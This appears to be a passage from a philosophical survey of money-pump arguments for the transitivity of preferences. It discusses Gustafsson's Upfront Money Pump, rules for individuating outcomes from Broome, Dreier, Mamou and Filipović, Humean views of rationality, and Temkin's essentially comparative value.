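| A− | yes | 0 |

Writing each ending with its path in brackets, her ranking is

A (no, no, no) ≻ C (no, no, yes) ≻ B (no, yes) ≻ A− (yes)

These preferences are transitive. At node 3 she prefers keeping A to taking C, so she would refuse. At node 2 she foresees that refusing leads to keeping A, which she prefers to B, so she would refuse there too. At node 1 refusing also leads to keeping A, which she prefers to paying for it. She turns down all three offers and leaves with the full professorship and all her money.

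Suppose the dean is away, two contracts are on his desk, and she may sign either one. With nobody to refuse, she chooses by title and salary, as she always did: A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone who recorded these choices using only the letters would write down a cycle. But she can rank all ten outcomes on a single scale. The four endings in the tree get 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. In each pair on the desk, the job she signs for gets 2 and the job she leaves gets 1. These numbers agree with every choice she makes.

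Her escape is an instance of a general result. Take any agent who uses backward induction and whose ranking of the four labelled endings is complete and transitive. At each node she compares the ending she can have at once with the one that refusing would lead to, and takes the better. The best of the four therefore wins every comparison it enters, and she finishes with it, or with one that ties for best. If she prefers keeping A for free to paying for it, A− is not the best ending, so she does not pay. Among agents with complete preferences, the Upfront Money Pump therefore works only on those who rank the labelled endings in a circle:

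A (no, no, no) ≻ A− (yes) ≻ B (no, yes) ≻ C (no, no, yes) ≻ A (no, no, no)

Labelling the endings by path does not by itself stop the pump, since someone could attend closely to paths and still have these preferences. With the endings labelled, though, the defender has to establish that the preferences among them also form a circle. The candidate's preferences between pairs of jobs on a desk do not logically imply this, but it follows once the stability assumption is added.

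The example is less helpful to someone who thinks that cyclic preferences can be rational. This candidate cares about refusing the dean, so "A", "B" and "C" don't fully describe the outcomes for her, and her preferences over outcomes aren't cyclic. Her case shows that an agent with transitive preferences can make choices that look cyclic when the outcomes are described too coarsely, but it leaves open whether an agent with truly cyclic preferences can be rational.

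### What unlimited labels cost

If anyone may add any label to an outcome, transitivity stops ruling anything out. To see why, take three options and label each with its rival. Write A_B for A when the alternative is B. There are now six outcomes, in three separate pairs:

{A_B, B_A}, {B_C, C_B}, {C_A, A_C}

No outcome appears in more than one pair, so we can number each outcome according to the agent's choice in its pair. The labelled outcome she chooses gets 1 and the one she rejects gets 0. If she is indifferent, both get ½. Ranking all six outcomes by these numbers agrees with each of her choices, and the ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. This method works for every possible pattern of choices and any number of options.

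An agent can prefer either option in a pair or be indifferent between them, so three pairs allow 27 patterns of preference. With plain letters, 13 of these patterns are transitive, but with labels, all 27 fit a transitive ranking.

Gustafsson traces this problem to the 1955 paper that contains the first example of a money pump. Anand (1990), in *Interpreting axiomatic (decision) theory*, proved that a suitable description can also make any transitive behaviour look intransitive. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. Let X mean "A if the alternative is B, and C if the alternative is A". Let Z mean "C if the alternative is B, and A if the alternative is C". In these terms she chooses X over B, B over Z, and Z over X. The labels are absurd, but transitivity alone doesn't rule them out, because it constrains a person's choices only after someone has settled which things count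 as the same.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a case in which relabelling outcomes justifies preferences that it shouldn't. Herb is choosing shares, and his only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat" is split into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", his preferences become transitive. But the return on Fiat shares does not depend on the alternative, so given Herb's objective, the difference between the two should not matter to him. This criticism relies on what Herb has said he wants, and it would not work against an investor who sincerely reported caring about the rejected shares as well as the return.

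If people may divide outcomes however they like, transitivity becomes an empty requirement, which is a problem for anyone who wants to defend it. This freedom also weakens the premise that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free. That premise concerns sourings, which are worse in a single respect. If the agent also cares about how she reached an outcome, A− and A differ in two respects, and the premise no longer clearly applies. Critics who want to argue that some cyclic preferences are rational also have a problem, because no preferences would count as cyclic. Gustafsson therefore answers Schick and Anand by denying that people may divide outcomes however they like.

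### Choices that nobody could offer

Labels also limit which choices are possible. The outcome A_B can occur only when B is the alternative, so nobody can offer a choice between A_B and C. Gustafsson calls a set of preferences practical if, for every preference in it, an agent could face a choice between the two things it compares. The six labelled outcomes form fifteen pairs, and an agent could face a choice in only three of them.

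This protects even someone whose preferences over labelled outcomes are cyclic. A cycle includes at least three outcomes, but here each outcome can be offered in a choice with only one other. Any cycle must therefore include preferences that no one could test, and the dean cannot build a decision tree around those preferences.

Gustafsson accepts that his argument needs the money pump to be a possible situation. He calls that assumption "substantial", because it might be impossible for some outcomes to occur in the order the pump requires.

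His most unusual example comes from population ethics and does not depend on labels. In the original world, a large number of people have very good lives. The expanded world adds very many people whose lives are only slightly worth living. The levelled world has the same people as the expanded one, but everyone's life is barely worth living, though slightly better than the worst lives in the expanded world. Total well-being is higher in the levelled world than in the expanded one. Many people have cyclic preferences among these worlds, because they prefer the original to the levelled, the levelled to the expanded, and the expanded to the original.

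An exploiter running the Upfront Money Pump on this cycle would have to offer the levelled world at node 2 and the expanded world at node 3. The same additional people would then have to come into existence along two different branches of the tree. Some philosophers think that a person's origin is essential to them. On a strong version of that view, each of us could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced us. If so, the people added on one branch could not be the same people as those added on the other, and the pump is impossible.

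Gustafsson rejects this view of origins. He argues that what is essential to a person should not depend on the direction of time, and that it is implausible that someone could die only in the way they actually will. That reply rests on disputed metaphysics. Examples involving jobs and coffee don't raise this issue, and whether the pump is possible in those cases depends only on how finely we describe the outcomes.

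### Indifference instead of identity

An outcome's description includes only what the agent cares about, so two histories count as the same outcome if they differ only in ways she is indifferent to. A defender of money pumps can therefore accept that the last outcome always differs from the first in more than money. For example, time has passed, and the candidate has spent part of an afternoon in the dean's office. The return assumption is that, apart from the money, she does not care about any difference between A and A−.

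Differences in time are easy to overlook. Suppose a woman likes to wear a red shirt on weekdays and a green one at weekends. She pays a dollar every Saturday to swap red for green, and another every Monday to swap back. Each Monday she has the red shirt again and is two dollars poorer, and this can go on for years. She is getting what she pays for, a green shirt at the weekend, so this is not a money pump, though it looks like one. Her preferences are not cyclic, because which shirt she prefers depends on the day.

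To remove this complication, replace the shirts with tickets. Each ticket entitles its holder to a shirt of a certain colour next Monday, and no one wears any of the shirts before then. Suppose the woman's preferences about what to wear that day are

red ≻ green ≻ yellow ≻ red

and suppose she has a ticket for red. If she considers each trade in isolation, she will swap it for yellow, swap yellow for green, and then pay a dollar to swap green for red. On Monday she wears the shirt she was going to wear anyway, with a dollar less in her purse. This time she has had nothing in return, because she only held the other tickets for a while and wore neither of the other shirts.

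Foresight does not stop her from paying if the offers come in the order of the Upfront Money Pump. The first offer is to keep her red ticket for a dollar, the second is a green ticket, and the third is a yellow one. Like the candidate, she pays at the start, provided she prefers the red ticket and a dollar less to the green ticket.

The example works if the woman cares only about the colour she wears on Monday and how much money she has. The two histories differ in many other ways, and her taste in shirts changes with the day of the week, but neither fact affects the argument. She could have worn red without paying, which she prefers, but she ends up wearing red after paying. The defender can therefore allow outcomes to be entire histories of the world and still run a money pump on her.

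But the tickets remove only some of the differences that she might care about. They ensure that her money doesn't buy her a weekend in a green shirt, but on Monday she may still mind having paid for a ticket she already had. If that would make her feel foolish all day in the red shirt, she could reasonably prefer to wear green. Wearing red after paying would then be worse for her than wearing red without paying, by more than a dollar, and the trades would no longer show that anything is wrong with her preferences.

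So the defender needs either evidence that the agent is indifferent to the history of offers or a reason why she ought to be. Evidence may be easy to find for shirts, since few people would give up a preferred colour because of how they got the ticket. That evidence would show that the people who are indifferent have a problem if their preferences are cyclic. But Gustafsson's conclusion is about every rational agent, including the few who do care about the history, so he needs a reason why they ought to be indifferent to it.

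### One choice among all three

If the trouble comes from the series of offers, one remedy is to remove the series, as Gustafsson proposed in 2013. Levy (2014) explains how this works in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. The dean puts all three contracts on the desk at once, and the candidate has to choose one. Whichever she takes, she could have had one she prefers. Gustafsson held in 2013 that this is the real defect in cyclic preferences, and that the dean's profit only illustrates it vividly. If so, it doesn't matter that she might avoid exploitation by seeing the dean's plan or making one of her own.

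In this version nobody pays and no outcome recurs, so the argument does not use the return assumption. The candidate also hasn't refused anything earlier. But under the stability assumption, an outcome also keeps its place in her ranking whatever else is on offer, and here the third job is always on offer. She prefers C to A when those are her only two options, and the argument assumes that she still does when B is available too.

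Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objects that a single choice among three jobs cannot reveal a cycle. The theory of revealed preference equates what people prefer with what they choose, so the job a person picks is the one she most prefers. A ranking with that job at the top is transitive. She could prefer another job to the one she picks only if she had shown that preference in an earlier choice, and then there would be a series of choices. Piper concludes that a cycle can exist only over time, and that learning from past choices and sticking to resolutions therefore remain relevant to the problem.

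This is convincing as a point about evidence, since an observer who sees the candidate sign one of three contracts has no grounds for attributing cyclic preferences to her. As a point about the preferences themselves, it depends on the theory of revealed preference, which Gustafsson does not accept. If preferences are dispositions, as he holds, someone can have all three preferences in the cycle before making any choice, just as a glass can be fragile without having broken. Piper anticipates this objection and replies that anyone who gives up revealed preference must explain how a person can choose one job while preferring another that she has never chosen. Dispositions seem to explain that well enough, but they are dispositions to compare two things, and the candidate is choosing among three.

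Gustafsson argues that we do not need to know which job she would take, because we can stipulate that she has to take one, and whichever she takes, she prefers another that was available. Levy replies that forcing her to choose guarantees only that she will choose something. Like Rabinowicz, Levy thinks that preferences between pairs of jobs may not settle what she prefers when all three are available. She might pick at random, or she might consider all three afresh and be content with A.

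According to Levy, the argument needs a principle such as the one economists call property α, which requires that if a person would choose an option from a set, she should also choose it from any subset that contains it. If the candidate takes A from all three, she should take A when only A and C are available, but she takes C instead. The same conflict arises if she takes B or C from the three, because for each job there is another she would choose over it in a pair. So anyone whose pairwise choices form a cycle must violate property α, whichever option she picks from the three. The principle is a version of the stability assumption, and someone who rejects that assumption will reject the principle too.

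In his later book, Gustafsson uses a more lenient rule for choosing among three or more options. It forbids an option only if some available alternative is preferred both to that option and to everything the option is preferred to. This rules out A− when A is available, since A is preferred to both A− and B. But it permits A, B and C. For example, C doesn't rule out A, because C is preferred to A but not to B, which A is preferred to. Under this rule, the candidate can sign any of the three contracts without doing anything wrong, and it takes a series of offers to exploit her.

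Levy also considers a person who prefers A to B, B to C-rather-than-B, and C-rather-than-A to A. Her two versions of C differ only in which option she turned down, and Levy supposes that rationality requires her to treat them as equivalent. Her preferences therefore violate the ban on cycles despite the different labels. Levy argues that the person may still regard C differently when choosing it would mean turning down both A and B. She can then choose A from the three without preferring C to A.

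If turning down A instead of B makes no difference to the value of C, one would expect turning down both to make no difference either. Turning down both could still matter, but it is hard to see what would justify that. Levy needs a rule that makes a rejected option irrelevant when there is only one but lets rejected options matter when there are two. Gustafsson needs a rule that makes them irrelevant in both cases but still allows for people who have a good reason to care about what they turned down.

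## Rules for when two outcomes count as the same

John Broome has an example about a man called Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. If he can stay at home or visit Rome, he stays at home, because cities bore him. If he can visit Rome or go mountaineering, he visits Rome, because mountains frighten him. But if he can stay at home or go mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks that staying at home would then be cowardly. (Visiting Rome instead of climbing strikes him as cultured, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) His preferences run in a circle:

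home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

Maurice can defend himself by saying that "home" covers two outcomes. Write H_R for staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and H_M for staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. Only H_M makes him a coward, so his ranking is

H_R ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H_M

and the circle is gone.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two desserts and will eat the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. Such cases are easy to produce because, as Filipović points out, they require only someone who cares about at least two things, one of which matters only in some of the pairs.

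Herb, the investor who wants only a high return but hates buying certain shares when certain others are on offer, can make the same defence. He can split "Fiat" into two outcomes, depending on which other shares are on offer, and his preferences are then no longer circular. If such splitting were unlimited, no preferences could violate transitivity. A useful rule would let Maurice split "home" but not let Herb split "Fiat".

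### Splitting only for a good reason

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, and as the same otherwise. He calls such a difference a justifier. In another version of the rule, people may distinguish as many outcomes as they like, but they must be indifferent between any two that no justifier separates. Herb's preferences are irrational under either version. Under the first, "Fiat" is one outcome, so his preferences are still cyclic. Under the second, "Fiat" can be two outcomes if he values them equally, but he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom.

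For Broome, a justifier has to make an outcome better or worse. If staying at home is cowardly when Maurice could be climbing, it is a worse way to spend the holiday, and he may count "home" as two different outcomes. If it isn't cowardly, the two versions of home are equally good and his preferences are irrational. This rule is attractive because it separates Maurice from Herb by the quality of their reasons, and neither man can justify his preferences just by insisting that he cares about the difference.

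The drawback is that nobody can apply the rule to Maurice without first settling whether his choice would be cowardly. Filipović reads Broome as giving Maurice a justifier if it would be. But Mamou takes the same rule to imply that H_R and H_M are the same outcome.

Filipović makes the difficulty worse by changing Maurice's reason. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to see real ones. He would surely feel silly, but it is unclear whether that makes the evening at home worse in the way Broome requires. To decide, we need to know whether it is reasonable to let a rejected trip affect one's view of the evening, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings that particular pairings cause.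 Filipović concludes that Broome would need a list of permitted feelings.

A defender of Broome could drop the list and ask instead how bad each feeling is to live with. If owning Fiat shares would make Herb miserable for months because he had passed up Volkswagen, his misery is a real drawback of the purchase, however odd its cause. That seems a reasonable answer, but it permits circular preferences whenever strong enough feelings accompany them, so the rule forbids less than it first appeared to.

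Bermúdez (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, raises a more general worry about theories that rank outcomes by how good they really are. He thinks they cannot guide action, because people cannot reason with the betterness relation itself. Maurice has only his own opinion about what is cowardly. If that opinion is wrong, the rule requires him to ignore something that still matters to him, and Filipović asks what he would gain by obeying it.

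### Merging only where indifference is required

Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule agrees with Broome's in most cases, but the two differ over preferential gaps, where someone neither prefers one outcome to the other nor is indifferent between them.

| What rationality allows between two outcomes | Broome's rule | Gustafsson's rule |
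|---|---|---|
| A preference, perhaps among other attitudes | different | different |
| Only indifference | same | same |
| Only a gap | same | different |
| A gap or indifference, but no preference | same | different |

Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who could look after his mother or fight for his country. Suppose these options are so different that it would be irrational to prefer either one, and also irrational to be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would then count them as the same outcome, because no preference between them is rational, while Gustafsson's rule would count them as different.

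He later argues that preferential gaps are irrational. If he is right, the last two rows of the table never apply and the rules always agree. But he needs a rule for outcomes earlier, in the argument against cycles, where he has not yet ruled out gaps.

Both rules can treat outcomes as different because of features that a particular agent doesn't care about. It is rational to prefer blue cups to white ones, so coffee in a blue cup and coffee in a white cup are different outcomes even for a drinker who never notices the cup. This causes no problem, because she can be indifferent between them.

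The coffee drinker raises another problem for Gustafsson's rule. If rationality requires her to be indifferent between cups that taste alike, then under the rule the one-lump and two-lump cups are the same outcome, and so are the two-lump and three-lump cups. The one-lump and three-lump cups must then be the same outcome too, yet she can tell them apart, so they are different outcomes. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup. Rationality therefore doesn't require her to be indifferent between the one-lump and two-lump cups.

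### The threat to Humeans

Both rules restrict what people may reasonably care about, and followers of David Hume think reason cannot do this. Hume wrote that someone who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched does not offend against reason. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?*, describes two positions based on this idea. Extreme Humeans think that no preferences are irrational, whether singly or in combination. Moderate Humeans agree about single preferences but think that some combinations, such as cyclic ones, are irrational. Expected utility theory, understood as a set of conditions on how preferences fit together, falls under the moderate position.

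Broome argues that a moderate Humean must either become extreme or stop being a Humean. Unless there is a limit on splitting outcomes, transitivity forbids nothing, and moderates are no more constrained than the extreme Humean. A limit would have to forbid Herb from preferring "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". But that would criticise a single preference for its content, which a Humean cannot do.

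Gustafsson is willing to restrict what people may prefer, and he acknowledges that this departs from purely formal decision theory. He argues separately that caring about refused offers is irrational.

Moderate Humeans have more grounds for criticising Herb than this argument suggests, and they don't need a rule about splitting outcomes to do so. Broome himself notes that they also accept a constraint on means and ends: if someone prefers the results of one action to those of another, and has no preference between the actions in themselves, it is irrational to prefer the second action. Herb claims to care only about returns. Expected returns are numbers, so ranking options by them can't produce a cycle, and at least one of his three preferences must conflict with his own goal.

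The same goes for a variation in which Herb believes Italian shares will do worse against German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Filipović uses this to show that banning labels of the form "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" would not be enough, since Herb can cite facts about the companies instead. But Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it rests on a false judgement, and Herb's forecast looks false.

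The harder case is a more candid Herb, who says he wants a good return and also minds which shares he passed up. His choices don't conflict with his goals, and he has made no mistake about the market, so a Humean has no obvious way to call him irrational. It is also less clear that anyone should, because he may simply have strange tastes.

### Preferences that no choice could express

James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate Humean in 1996. Instead of limiting what people may care about, he asked them for more preferences.

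Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs. He could actually face three of them: H_R against Rome, Rome against mountaineering, and mountaineering against H_M. He could never face H_R against mountaineering, because H_R means staying at home when the alternative is Rome. For similar reasons, he could never face Rome against H_M, or H_R against H_M. But he can imagine these choices, for example by asking himself whether he would rather climb or stay at home if staying involved no cowardice. Dreier calls the resulting preferences non-practical and thinks transitivity applies to them too.

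This means transitivity rules out some preferences. Since Maurice ranks H_R above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above H_M, he must also prefer H_R to mountaineering, Rome to H_M, and H_R to H_M. He could answer each of these three comparisons with a preference either way or with indifference, so there are 27 possible sets of answers, and only one satisfies transitivity. Someone who had never noticed that his choices formed a circle, or who didn't care how home compared with the particular alternative, might well violate it.

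Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard version of expected utility theory, also relies on imaginary choices, odd as that may seem for a theory of rational action. It includes preferences over acts that have the same result whatever the world is like, and real people rarely get to choose such acts.

Herb can pass the test, however. If he likes getting a Fiat when the alternative is a Renault, he can easily prefer that outcome, in imagination, to a Volkswagen, and also to a Fiat when the alternative is a Volkswagen. Filipović objects that adding these preferences does nothing to explain why Herb's choices are rational. Dreier thinks the test is useful because an action's rationality depends on the preferences behind it, and their rationality depends on the agent's other preferences. A Humean can consistently hold this view, but only by giving up on ruling out Herb's preferences. The test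 can catch people who invent an excuse without thinking it through, but anyone whose strange attitudes are complete will pass.

Mamou argues that the test also gives wrong answers. Mauricette loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to staying at home. She loves Rome, so she prefers it to mountaineering, but she prefers home to Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Unlike Maurice, she would not prefer H_R to mountaineering, so she fails the test he passes. Yet her preferences seem just as reasonable as his. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she does prefer H_R to mountaineering, since she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes, although this preference has little to do with the circle in her choices.

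These examples seem to show only that each person must split the right outcome. Mauricette's special pairing is between Rome and home, so she should split "Rome":

Rome (instead of mountaineering) ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome (instead of home)

Nothing in her story prevents her from having the non-practical preferences that go with this ranking. Mamou expects a reply like this and objects that it asks too much of her, because she would have to check every comparison that might matter. The number of comparisons does grow quickly. Three options, each labelled by its alternative, give 12 comparisons that nobody could offer, and ten options give 3,960. But if preferences are dispositions, as Gustafsson holds, she need not have worked through these comparisons in advance.

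Non-practical preferences pose another problem for anyone who wants to defend transitivity with a money pump. Suppose Maurice, asked to imagine the choice, says he would prefer mountaineering to H_R. His preferences are then cyclic despite the labels, since H_R ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ H_R. But no exploiter can offer him mountaineering in exchange for H_R, so the money pump doesn't work.

Gustafsson uses his rule about indifference to avoid this problem. He argues that Maurice may care about cowardice but not about the alternative as such, so rationality requires him to be indifferent between H_R and staying at home without being a coward. The rule therefore counts these two outcomes as the same. Someone could offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and a weekend at home that wasn't cowardly, perhaps just after he had returned from a more dangerous climb. The pump is possible again,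 but only if we accept a claim about what Maurice may care about, the kind of claim Dreier wanted to avoid.

### Describing everything at the start

Mamou thinks Broome gives decision theory a task that belongs elsewhere. Before anyone can judge whether preferences are consistent, they need a description of the decision problem, and Mamou argues that this description must already include everything relevant that the agent cares about. In a textbook example, someone bets money on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. If she liked some colours for their own sake, each outcome would have to include the ball's colour. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that she cares only about the money.

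On this view, Maurice's preferences are cyclic and irrational if three outcomes capture everything he cares about, but transitive if it takes four. He has to choose one description, and he cannot switch from three outcomes to four when someone points out the cycle. Decision theory gives the consequences of each description, but determining which one is right requires a separate theory that nobody has yet worked out. Mamou concludes that moderate Humeans can keep transitivity without taking a position on splitting outcomes.

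An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates why the two jobs are separate. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. But when the options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody dies to 400 people dying for certain. The numbers are the same, so researchers usually call these choices inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes people care only about the numbers. If "saved" and "not dead" meant different things to them, the two questions would be different decision problems.

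One might hope to avoid the issue by using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of an option does not depend on how finely we divide it. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of staying at home is an average of its values with and without cowardice, weighted by how likely each is:

V(home) = P(not cowardly | home) · V(home, not cowardly) + P(cowardly | home) · V(home, cowardly)

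Suppose home without cowardice is worth 10, Rome 7, mountaineering 5, and home with cowardice 2. If staying at home is equally likely to be cowardly or not, "home" is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, which puts it between Rome and mountaineering, so Maurice's preferences don't form a circle. But once Maurice knows what the alternative is, he also knows whether staying at home would be cowardly, so staying is worth either 10 or 2, not 6. Mamou therefore thinks Jeffrey's theory doesn't settle the question. Maurice can still say that "home" was not an accurate description of what he was choosing.

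Mamou's view explains well what decision theorists do when they set up a problem, and it prevents people from changing their description halfway through. It does not stop the candid Herb, who says from the beginning that he cares about which shares he passes up. Filipović argues that it couldn't, because the agent's interests determine both how to divide the outcomes and how to rank them. If Herb values Fiat differently in two situations, that gives him a reason to divide it, and his preferences no longer form a circle by the time transitivity is applied. Mamou leaves the question of whether some divisions are illegitimate to the missing theory of description, and concedes that an objection to Humeanism might still succeed there.

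### Whether the Humean loses the money pump

Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that Humeans who adopt Mamou's solution can no longer use money pumps to justify the axioms, so they must either accept Broome's conclusions or give up one of their main arguments.

His later paper uses Maurice to show how a money pump can work on someone whose preferences are transitive when outcomes are finely divided. Maurice starts with a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to swap it for Rome, and a little more to swap Rome for staying at home. Then someone offers him mountaineering again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time to take the trip. He ends up with the trip he started with and has lost three payments.

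Broome had already dismissed this sort of exploitation as sharp practice. The last offer turns an innocent holiday at home into a cowardly one, and Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the exploiter has no unfair advantage, such as knowing something that Maurice doesn't.

But if Maurice knows which offers are coming, he won't make all three payments. He foresees that if he swaps Rome for home, he will accept the next offer and go up a mountain. He prefers Rome to the mountain, so he pays once, goes to Rome and stops. The exploiter gets three payments only if he knows about the last offer and Maurice doesn't, which is an unfair advantage.

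The Upfront Money Pump looks more threatening. Maurice starts with a holiday at home and is offered the chance to pay a small fee to avoid any further offers. If he declines, he is offered Rome, and if he declines that, mountaineering. At the third offer he would go mountaineering to avoid being a coward, so at the second he would take Rome. He therefore pays the fee at the first, unless paying to avoid the later offers also strikes him as cowardly. The fee buys him a holiday at home without cowardice, which he ranks above everything else in the tree. He could have stayed at home for free only by refusing the climb, which is the ending he likes least. He appears to have paid for the holiday he already had only if we record nothing but his destination.

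Foresight and a transitive ranking of the endings are enough to protect Maurice, as they were for the candidate who enjoyed refusing the dean. Maurice's case therefore does not show that someone with transitive preferences can be exploited.

Mamou's Humean can still use money pumps against some preferences that are not transitive. The woman with the shirt tickets cares only about the colour she will wear on Monday and how much money she has. The description of her outcomes leaves out nothing she cares about, yet her preferences among them are cyclic, and she pays for the ticket she already has. The Humean can point this out without telling her what to care about.

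Mamou's Humean cannot use money pumps against someone whose outcomes are all labelled with their alternatives, because any cycle would then include non-practical preferences. Filipović's dilemma holds for such agents. The Humean either accepts that money pumps do not support transitivity for them, or limits how they label outcomes, as Broome said she must.

### Requirements that hold in some domains

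In his 2024 paper, Filipović recommends that decision theorists stop splitting outcomes. An outcome would then be something a person could have whatever else was on offer, such as staying at home or going to Rome. Maurice's preferences would be cyclic, and since they also seem reasonable, transitivity would be a requirement of rationality in some domains but not in others.

He argues that rules like Broome's lead to this conclusion anyway. What counts as cowardly varies with culture and circumstance, so under Broome's rule two people could have the same preferences for the same reasons, but only one of them would be rational, because of where they lived.

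Under Filipović's definition, outcomes with different histories can count as different, so a hundred dollars that a person stole is a different outcome from a hundred dollars that they were given. But a person's history also includes what they have refused. Suppose Maurice turns down a climb on Monday and chooses between home and Rome on Tuesday. Both of Tuesday's options include Monday's refusal, whatever else is available that day. In a series of offers, the definition therefore seems to readmit some of the detail it was meant to exclude.

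Filipović uses two ideas to explain how people could choose well with cyclic preferences. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges a decision rule by how well it performs in a particular environment. Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing means taking the first option that is good enough. If home, Rome and mountaineering are all acceptable to Maurice, he can take the first one that comes up and stop, so he never trades in a circle even though his preferences are cyclic.

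Whether this protects him depends on what counts as the first option. If the first option is the holiday he already has, he refuses every offer and loses nothing, but he would also refuse an exchange that made him better off. If it is the exploiter's first offer, and a holiday at home with a small fee is good enough, he pays the fee in the Upfront Money Pump.

Filipović also cites Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), who reviewed more than a hundred studies and found no evidence that people who violate the axioms fall victim to money pumps. That is a good reason not to worry much about exploiters. Gustafsson replies that people who change their preferences to stop losing money have learned the lesson of the argument.

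Filipović calls his proposal a draft, and its largest gap concerns which domains are exempt. He suggests that cyclic preferences can be rational when someone ranks options by two or more features, and different features matter in different pairings. Maurice qualifies for this exemption, and the original Herb does not because Herb claims to care about only one thing. But the candid Herb cares about both the return and the shares he passes up, so he also seems to qualify. To exclude him, we would need to say which features are worth caring about, as Broome tries to do with his rule.

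### Value that depends on the alternative

The philosopher Larry Temkin also leaves outcomes undivided, but he asks which outcomes are better, whereas Filipović asks what people may prefer. In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) describes two views of how good an outcome is. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on what the outcome itself is like, and can be represented by a number or a range of numbers. Since numbers are ordered, "better than" must then be transitive. On the Essentially Comparative View, the considerations that bear on an outcome can change with the alternative it is compared to. If we apply this view to Maurice, staying at home is one outcome, and cowardice counts against it only in comparison with mountaineering.

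Temkin's main example is a series of very long lives. The first includes two years of excruciating pain and 15 mosquito bites a month. The second includes four years of pain that is almost as bad, with the same number of bites. The third includes eight years of pain slightly milder than that, and so on. The last life includes no such pain, but 16 bites a month. Most people think each life is better than the next, because doubling the duration of the pain outweighs a slight reduction in its intensity. They also think the last life is better than the first, because one extra mosquito bite a month matters far less than two years of agony, so their judgements form a cycle.

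Temkin's explanation is that people use different principles to compare different pairs of lives. When two lives contain similar kinds of pain, they compare the totals. When one contains agony and the other only mosquito bites, they think no number of bites could add up to the agony. Each principle applies only to some comparisons, so the resulting preferences need not be transitive.

This example is much harder to redescribe than Maurice's. A holiday at home might really be cowardly, but a life with two years of agony does not seem to gain a new feature when someone compares it with a life containing four. Broome's and Gustafsson's rules would probably forbid counting it as two different outcomes. The circle would then remain, and Broome and Gustafsson would have to say that at least one of the judgements is mistaken. Temkin thinks we should consider giving up transitivity instead. Broome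 would deny that a relation that runs in a circle is betterness, because he takes transitivity to be part of the meaning of "better than".

The philosopher Ingmar Persson has suggested that transitivity could fail even if an outcome's value depended only on what that outcome was like. Temkin replies with a case in which outcomes X and Z differ in value, and outcome Y is supposed to be exactly as good as both. If Y's value depends only on Y, it is the same in every comparison, so it can match X's value or Z's, but not both. So if Y is as good as each of them, its value must change with the comparison.

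Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that comparative value is at most necessary for a failure of transitivity, not sufficient. In the example of Maurice's holidays, suppose Rome is worth 7, mountaineering is worth 5, and home is worth 10 when the alternative is Rome. If cowardice reduces the value of home to 2 when the alternative is mountaineering, the ranking is circular, because home is better than Rome, Rome is better than mountaineering, and mountaineering is better than home. If cowardice reduces it only to 6, the value of home still depends on the alternative, but the ranking is transitive, because home is now better than mountaineering as well as Rome.

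Temkin therefore needs cases where the comparison changes an outcome's value enough to reverse a ranking, and he intends the series of lives to be one. Someone whose preferences followed those judgements would be vulnerable to the longer version of the Upfront Money Pump, if anyone could offer such lives. Temkin's account explains how the judgements could all be correct, but it would not stop that person from paying to keep a life they could have had for free.

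## Whether the way an outcome was reached may matter

By the time the dean makes his last offer in the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate has turned him down twice. She still holds the full professorship (A) and may swap it for the assistant professorship (C). The pump works only if she would swap, as she would if she were simply choosing between those two contracts. Gustafsson gets this step from separability, which he states as the principle that whether an option at a choice node is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can reach from that node.

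At node 3 she can reach only A and C, and she takes C because she prefers it. The offers she refused make no difference, because they lie on branches that are now closed to her. At node 2 separability rules out any influence from the offer she refused at node 1, and she takes B because she foresees that refusing it would lead to C. At node 1 she can still reach the whole tree, so separability excludes nothing, but she pays only because of what she expects to do at the other two nodes. If something in her past could rationally make her keep A at node 3, she could refuse to pay and still end up with A.

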